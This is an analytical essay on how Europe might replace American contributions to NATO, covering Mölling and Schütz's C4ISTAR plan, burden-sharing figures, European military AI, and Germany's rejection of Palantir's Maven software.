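Mölling and Schütz wanted Europe to have the complete C4ISTAR chain, with an emphasis on target acquisition. They estimated that replacing the American part in full might take a decade, including training people and writing new doctrine, though some elements could be ready within months or a few years. In the meantime, armies could buy commercial services such as satellite pictures.

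They did not want Europe to copy American forces piece by piece. The war in Ukraine had shown how hard it is to win control of the air or advance quickly, so Europeans might choose a more static defence and use ground-launched missiles instead of aircraft. Stewart expects Europe to fight in much the same way, but out of weakness. Europe would need longer to destroy Russian air defences, and it has hundreds of long-range precision missiles rather than thousands. It can replace air strikes with ground-launched missiles only once it has enough of them.

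Under the plan, Europe's defence planning should take account of Ukraine's forces, which could pose a serious problem for Russia. European governments should also invest directly in Ukraine's arms industry, following the "Danish model" of paying Ukrainian manufacturers to equip Ukraine's army. This would leave more European production for Europe's own forces. The EU would have a limited role, helping industry, supporting space-based surveillance and large infrastructure projects, training people and coordinating civil defence.

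The plan allowed five years for an initial capability, until about 2030, and ten for the whole transition, until about 2035. The timetable depended on Russia needing time to rebuild its forces, and Mölling and Schütz acknowledged that Europe would be vulnerable during the transition. In December 2025 RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried a report that Pentagon officials had asked Europe to take over most of NATO's conventional capabilities, from intelligence to missiles, by 2027. Some European officials thought this unrealistic.

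### How much the United States contributes

Mölling and Schütz wrote that NATO had about two thirds of the capabilities it needed for its new regional defence plans, and about half without the United States. The United States therefore supplied about a quarter of the capabilities NATO had, or one sixth of those it needed.

In round numbers, if the plans call for 600 units of capability, NATO has 400, of which the United States provides 100. If the Americans leave, 300 units will be missing, 200 of which are missing already. On these figures, two thirds of the gap that Europe would face alone exists even with the United States in NATO.

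The commentary also says that the plans assume the United States will carry about 40 per cent of the military burden. In the example, 40 per cent of the requirement would be 240 units, far more than the 100 lost when the Americans leave. If both figures referred to the same things, the United States would be supplying less than half of its assigned share and the other allies more than 80 per cent of theirs. That seems unlikely, given how much stronger the American armed forces are.

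One figure probably describes how the plans divide the work, and the other which capabilities exist today. "Burden" may also give more weight to expensive items such as satellites, which a simple count would treat like any other unit. Mölling and Schütz neither explain the figures nor cite a source for them. Outsiders would struggle to check them, because ICDS's *Hague Summit Series* (2025) found no detailed public information on what the plans expect from the United States.

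Other officials have given roughly similar figures. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of defence planning, said in March 2025 that allies were 30 per cent behind on their existing targets, according to Defense News' *NATO to ask allies for 30% capability boost, top commander says* (2025). That means they had met 70 per cent, which is close to two thirds. He also wanted to raise the targets by 30 per cent, which would reduce the share met to about 54 per cent. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, put the American share of the forces pledged to the alliance's plans at 44 per cent in 2025, which the allies had agreed to reduce to 30 per cent over ten years.

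In April 2026 Mölling and Schütz wrote that the United States would provide only 50 per cent of NATO's combat power from 2027, "significantly less than today". They can't be using the same measure as Rutte, whose figure was already below 50 per cent in 2025. All these numbers are better treated as rough indications.

The loss of one sixth may also understate the damage, because European weapons that depend on American enablers would still count in full.

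### Where AI would fit

Of the items on the list, AI could help most with target acquisition and command and control. Software that searches images and merges reports might partly offset the smaller staffs and slower decisions that Stewart expects in a European-led NATO.

Mölling and Schütz never mention AI in the commentary, and their case for a full C4ISTAR chain would be the same if human analysts did all the work. Vandier, by contrast, named AI tools and drones as priorities, partly because Europe could draw on civilian technology for them, and said that NATO had "a real issue" with command tools. Even so, ICDS found it unclear in June 2025 how AI and autonomous systems would fit into the regional defence plans. In their 2026 article, Mölling and Schütz called for European armies to connect their digital systems quickly, including those for intelligence and targeting, but again did not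 mention AI.

Better software would not make up for missing sensors, because a model can't find a rocket launcher that no satellite has photographed. The National's *Europe warned of gaping defence holes when US departs* (2025), reporting on an IISS study, described Europe as weak in satellites and in the means to launch them. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launched more times in the first half of 2025 than Europe's Ariane and Vega rockets together had since 2015.

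### "Only a question of time"

The most optimistic claim in the 2025 commentary is that replacing American options, or finding alternatives to them, is "only a question of time". Mölling and Schütz reasoned that Europe's arms industry can make most types of equipment itself. The claim is almost certainly true if time is unlimited, but Europe has only as long as Russia takes to rebuild. They also noted that Europe is short of skilled workers and has no manufacturers of some products, such as heavy helicopters.

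The American cuts of 2026 were a first test of whether Europe could replace US forces in NATO. *Europeans to fill almost all gaps left by US in NATO defense* (Siebold, 2026) reports, citing a military source, that the United States would reduce the F-15 fighters it pledged to NATO by a third, to 99, and its large surveillance and attack drones by half, to 12. Destroyers would fall from 17 to 9 and refuelling aircraft from 79 to 63. NATO's supreme commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, said that European allies had largely filled the gaps "in a matter of weeks". The main exception was strategic bombers.

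This is encouraging, but a destroyer cannot be built in a few weeks, so the allies must have pledged forces they already had, which does little to increase Europe's total strength. The cuts were also partial, and most of the refuelling aircraft stayed. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, was more cautious, saying that Europeans could compensate for the cuts, "but not everything right away", according to Newswav's *US pressures European NATO allies to shoulder greater share of assets*.

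Some American capabilities would take Europe much longer to replace. NATO relies on American ships and bases for the interceptors that can hit ballistic missiles at high altitude, and Stewart writes that this layer of defence would effectively disappear without the United States. European forces would then have only systems that engage missiles near the end of their flight.

Mölling and Schütz allowed for Europe to buy abroad, which made the deadlines easier to meet. They wanted governments to put effectiveness before efficiency, accept poor terms and use the global market where possible. Europeans would probably keep buying spare parts and ammunition for American equipment already in service, such as the Patriot air defence system, or make them under licence.

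This saves time but preserves some of the dependence that the plan is meant to reduce. As Stewart explains, the F-35 needs American parts and regular updates to its mission data. Without them, more aircraft would stay on the ground and the sensors on the rest would become less effective. Making ammunition under licence helps with supply, but it doesn't give the buyer control of the software.

Political quarrels can interfere as well. In May 2026 Trump cancelled a planned deployment of Tomahawks and other long-range missiles to Germany after Chancellor Merz criticised the American war with Iran, according to RUSI's *As US Scales Back Forces Earmarked for NATO, Opportunity Opens for Europe*. Germany is now trying to buy its own Tomahawks, which would at least protect it against another cancelled deployment.

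Some US allies have begun to choose non-American suppliers where they exist. Denmark chose the Franco-Italian SAMP/T air defence system over Patriot, and Canada plans to buy early-warning aircraft from Sweden's Saab instead of Boeing.

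## 2026: the arguments tested against Europe's military AI

In 2026 Mölling wrote much about defending Europe without the United States but very little about AI. He and Schütz set out a "plan B" for NATO in *Der Spiegel* on 4 April, and the European Policy Centre published an English version five days later. A shorter version appeared on 16 June in Maisuradze and Taylor's *Countdown to the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026), a collection of short papers written before the July summit. None of the three versions mentions AI.

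Mölling and Schütz came closest to the subject in June, when they wrote that the immediate priority should be to make European armed forces "interoperable at speed ...". This included intelligence, command, communications, logistics and targeting.

In the April version, Mölling and Schütz expected Europe's armed forces to remain different from one another for the foreseeable future, so they wanted to connect them at their "interfaces" rather than merge them into one army. In software, an interface is an agreed form in which one system passes data to another, such as a target's position, its type and the time of the sighting. Two armies can then use different recognition models and still share a map. This would help military AI, but armies would need it just as much if people entered every report by hand.

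Mölling's other work that year had less to do with military AI. In February he warned in *Do we really want a German atomic bomb?* against seeing nuclear weapons as a quick and easy way to make Germany secure. The October briefing on NATO's strategy treats autonomous systems as one item among many. Testing his arguments on AI requires checking whether two of his general claims hold for software, namely that Europe exploits technology too slowly and that it can replace American equipment given time.

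### Research and deployment

Europe has two problems that could put it behind in military AI: its companies and laboratories produce too little, and its armed forces are slow to buy and use what exists. In 2021, Mölling complained mostly about the second.

Europe's weakness in production is easiest to see in civilian technology. Csernatoni, in Carnegie Europe's *Europe Needs a Strategy for its Turn to New Defense Tech* (2026), cites an estimate that the EU imports around 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure. Most of the foundation models used there (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) also come from elsewhere. Csernatoni points out that a model that automates office work can also help with intelligence analysis, targeting or logistics. This applies Mölling's argument about civilian technology to AI more directly than he did.

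Venture capital shows a similar gap, with about $70 billion invested in the United States over the past decade and €7 billion in Europe. The European figure must rest on a narrow definition, because the NATO Innovation Fund counted €5.3 billion for start-ups in defence, security and resilience in 2024 alone. Venture capital also largely funds the development and sale of products, so it is a better guide to which companies can grow than to the quality of European research.

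The EU funds military research through the European Defence Fund. In March 2026 the European Policy Centre (2026) described the fund as a remedy for decades of underinvestment and fragmentation, but called the future of research funding uncertain because governments were concentrating on immediate operational needs. A new round of awards followed in April, but it did not settle how much the EU would spend in later years. Mölling's 2024 advice to subsidise the production of proven weapons first also favours immediate needs. It was sensible for an army short of ammunition, but it may leave less money for research.

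Germany plans its own defence technology fund. The companies it backs would presumably depend on orders from defence ministries, as those backed by NATO's fund do.

The evidence of slow deployment is more specific. In March 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found considerable gaps in the German military's capabilities on the "digital battlefield". It mostly proposed organisational remedies, namely a change of attitude in the armed forces and the defence ministry, and different planning and procurement. NATO governments promised in 2025 to buy new technology faster, but their procurement has still not fully adapted, according to one of the papers in Maisuradze and Taylor's collection.

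In the same collection, Chris Kremidas-Courtney of the European Policy Centre writes that Europe has significant space-based assets and analytical capacity but struggles to turn the data into intelligence fast enough for a major war. Military AI could help without new satellites, but Europe would need software that works with its existing sensors and staff who trust it enough to act on the results.

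Germany has at least begun to organise its military use of AI. In *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie* ("Sovereignty does not mean autarky"), Locker and Brink (2026) interviewed General Michael Vetter about the German military's new AI concept, the reconnaissance project Uranos KI, and the military's insistence on its own operating system for drones. Such a system could help Germany avoid the lock-in that worried participants in Mölling's 2021 workshop.

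Developers also lack military data. On 25 September 2026 the British defence ministry opened a collection of battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs to up to twelve British firms, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026). The collection holds more than six million object detections, which the firms will use to train models for drone swarms. Their proposals must benefit both Britain and Ukraine.

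Civilian photo collections lack this kind of material. The six million detections may be less varied than they sound, though, if many show the same vehicle in successive video frames. A model trained on footage from the Ukrainian steppe may also do worse in a Finnish forest. Besides recognising objects, the drones in a swarm must divide the targets among themselves so that they don't all attack the same tank. The scheme still supports a point in Mölling and Schütz's 2025 plan, which treated Ukraine as a contributor to European defence rather than only a recipient of aid.

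### What is known about China

Europe's position relative to China is harder to judge. In the CSDS brief, the German officer Gerrit Wissler compares how China and Europe buy weapons, but the comparison reveals little about how well Chinese military AI works. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat record to compare with Ukraine's. Its published spending doesn't help much either, for the reasons Clapp gives.

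Europe's dependence on Chinese hardware is better documented. On 11 November 2026 the German defence ministry said its armed forces had banned Chinese drones from training and were replacing them with European models, according to Digital Journal's *German military bans Chinese-made drones* (2026). German soldiers had therefore still been training with drones from China, a partner of Russia, more than four and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine.

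The ban also gives some support to Mölling's view that Europe can make most types of equipment itself, because Germany found European substitutes for a product it no longer wanted to buy abroad. But training drones are among the simpler things an army uses, and a European label does not show where the motors, batteries and chips came from.

### Maven and the German refusal

NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. Maven merges sensor data into one map and helps staff plan logistics and find targets. Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a German officer in charge of military mobility at NATO, called its military value enormous, according to Particle News' *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir's Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*. In his experience, it speeds up decisions because staff spend less time preparing data.

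The German military nevertheless decided against Palantir for its own cloud and AI project. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads its cyber and information service, was interested in what the software could do. But he told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* in late April 2026 that Palantir did not meet key requirements and that giving industry staff access to national data was "unthinkable" at present, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026). Xpert.Digital, a business blog, reports that Palantir's own employees operate the software at NATO, which makes his objection clearer.

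His objection was to how Palantir runs the product, not to its performance. If German soldiers could operate Maven themselves on German computers, much of the objection might disappear. A European supplier whose employees did the same jobs as Palantir's would raise a similar problem, at least if Daum's words about "industry" are taken literally. Großwald's summary limits them to the staff of foreign manufacturers, which is a different rule and would favour German companies.

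Some of Palantir's critics in Germany worry about civil liberties. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that the domestic intelligence service had also refused to use the company's software. A lawyer for the civil rights group GFF supported the reported refusal. In 2023, the group won a case in which the Constitutional Court struck down rules in the state of Hesse that allowed indiscriminate automated data analysis. This dispute is about the state's use of citizens' data and is separate from Daum's worry about what a company might learn about the state.

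Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in May that he was surprised by Germany's position and defended his company's record in war. Harici's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp criticizes Germany over reluctance to award military contracts* also quotes Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as wanting a European alternative "in the long term", which suggests that he did not think one was ready. Admiral Vandier went further that month, saying that Maven had no real competitor. Karp has software to sell, and Vandier has some reason to think well of Maven because he answers for an alliance that has already bought it.

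Several European companies hope to prove them wrong. Xpert.Digital names Almato from Stuttgart, Orcrist from Berlin and ChapsVision from Paris as the competitors for the German contract. Großwald notes that Daum named nobody and suggests different candidates, including Altra, a Helsing system that some German units already have, and a supercomputer from the French company Atos. A supercomputer could run a program like Maven but not replace it, so Großwald's list consists partly of components that someone would still have to put together.

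France has its own alternative, Arcadia, and has been in dispute with Germany over it. A French product would reduce dependence on the United States, but it would give Germany the control over data that Daum demanded only if France accepted the same conditions. The dispute fits what Mölling and Hellmonds wrote in 2023, that no government would act against its own industrial interests. Europe could end up with three or four national systems, each too small to compete with Palantir.

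### Whether Europe can replace American software

Mölling and Schütz were writing about military capabilities in general when they claimed that replacing American options is "only a question of time." Software has a great advantage here because supplying a second army doesn't require a second factory. The best evidence that a country can do without Maven comes from Ukraine. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that commentators give particular drones too much credit for Ukraine's progress in 2026 and overlook Delta, the country's command-and-control system. Ukraine developed Delta while fighting a much larger enemy.

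NATO is unlikely to have its own Delta in a year. Its 32 members have different classification rules, maps and radios, whereas Ukraine has one army, one high command and daily combat to show which features are useless. Copying the code takes seconds, but connecting each new sensor to it, agreeing who may see the results and training thousands of staff takes much longer. Money alone won't speed this work up much.

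Losing a foreign software supplier also does harm sooner than losing a missile supplier, because an army can stockpile missiles. If Palantir withdrew the employees who run Maven at NATO, the system might work for a while, but nobody would correct its errors or connect new data sources. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Code, clouds, satellite* argues that the EU can import weapons but must not outsource the digital systems that connect them. It also mentions the Iranian drones that hit large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. An army that moves its data home gains control over who sees them, but it also has to protect the data centres from attack.

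A European program would still need data, and Everts and Scazzieri find in *Defending Europe, deterring Russia* (2026) that Europeans depend heavily on the United States for intelligence and for command and control.

The 2025 claim holds up fairly well for the software, provided that governments agree on what to buy, but it is much weaker for the data and experience that make the software useful. Mölling and Schütz allowed up to ten years for replacing the whole American part of C4ISTAR, and nothing in the Maven case suggests this was too pessimistic.

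Germany's refusal is not yet a full test of the claim. Rohrschneider noted that NATO members may choose other software as long as it connects to the alliance's programs. Germany can therefore keep Palantir out of its national systems while German officers at NATO headquarters continue to use Maven. The decision may not be final either, because Harici's *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns* (2026) presents it as the military's current position.

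### What Europe should do first

ICDS (2026) made the most ambitious proposal, in a brief on AI published on 24 November. The institute called for European allies to build an entire AI ecosystem of their own, including advanced models, so that they could coordinate attacks on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace without the United States.

NATO had agreed on principles for the responsible use of military AI, and Europeans assumed that the United States and the American weapons they bought would comply with them. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has put speed first to compete with China. A presidential memorandum calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced models, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. A European army that buys an American system may get one designed to rules it would not have chosen.

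The strength of the case depends on the task. A drone that follows a marked vehicle needs only a small model, which European companies can already train. Advanced models matter more at headquarters, where staff must interpret thousands of reports in several languages. Even there, an army could run a foreign model on its own computers if the supplier agreed to provide a copy. The supplier could not then switch it off, but the copy would become outdated as newer versions came out.

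Mölling shares the aim of being able to fight without American help. He prefers proven products and small steps, a more modest approach than building an entire ecosystem, which would take longer and cost more. Vetter's slogan about sovereignty without autarky is closer to his position.

Csernatoni and Wissler both think Europe is spending before it has thought enough, but they see different gaps. Csernatoni wants the EU's next security strategy to explain what kinds of conflict the new technology is for, how much foreign technology Europe can accept, and how people will remain accountable when AI systems act at machine speed. Csernatoni considers the EU's current projects for drones, missile defence and the eastern border necessary, but thinks they show more about how Europe would absorb an attack than about how it would take the initiative.

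Wissler is more concerned with how armies fight. New technology changes war only when armed forces combine it with new operational concepts and reorganise themselves around it. In Ukraine, soldiers and programmers now adapt software within weeks or even days. A European army that bought the same drones but kept its old staff procedures would benefit much less from them. Wissler wants Europeans to run their own wargames regularly instead of leaving the hardest strategic thinking to the United States.

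Mölling has made a version of this argument since 2021, when he complained that Europe had no priorities to guide investment. In the April article, he and Schütz repeated that a procurement list could not solve the problem alone. Their October briefing with Heinemann, on how Europeans would fight without American capabilities, is also close to Wissler's view.

Wissler criticises European governments for putting older equipment first, whereas Mölling and Schütz recommended in their 2024 memo that Germany buy more of it. Both positions could be right for different years. An army that has to be ready by 2030 can't wait for a finished theory of autonomous war, but the howitzers it orders now will still be in service long after that. Mölling also says much less than Csernatoni about human control over AI. In his 2026 articles he asks who in Europe would decide on escalation, but not how much of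 that decision software should prepare.

Vandier would keep the American products and insist that they work with everyone else's. This lets NATO's staff use Maven now and spares the alliance a long search for a replacement that may turn out worse. His position resembles Mölling and Schütz's demand for interoperable digital systems, but they want European forces to be able to work together if American support is late, limited or blocked. A network that runs through an American product does not ensure this.

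Even the connections between military systems can create dependence. ECFR warns that whoever sets the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. If NATO's standard for describing a target followed Maven's data format, Germany could still buy a rival system, but its supplier would have to rewrite part of that system every time Palantir changed the format. An open standard controlled by the allies would avoid this, though they would have to agree on it first.

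GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* sees a further risk in the split between NATO, which prioritises interoperability, and the EU, which cares more about technological sovereignty. The Slovak think tank worries less about the two approaches competing than about them drifting apart unmanaged. An EU-funded command system that could not exchange data with NATO's would be of little use in defending Lithuania, even if it served the EU's industrial policy.

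Mölling and Schütz would give this job to European political and military leaders working inside NATO. That would avoid building a second set of headquarters, but it would mean negotiating the standards in an alliance whose commands are already introducing Maven.
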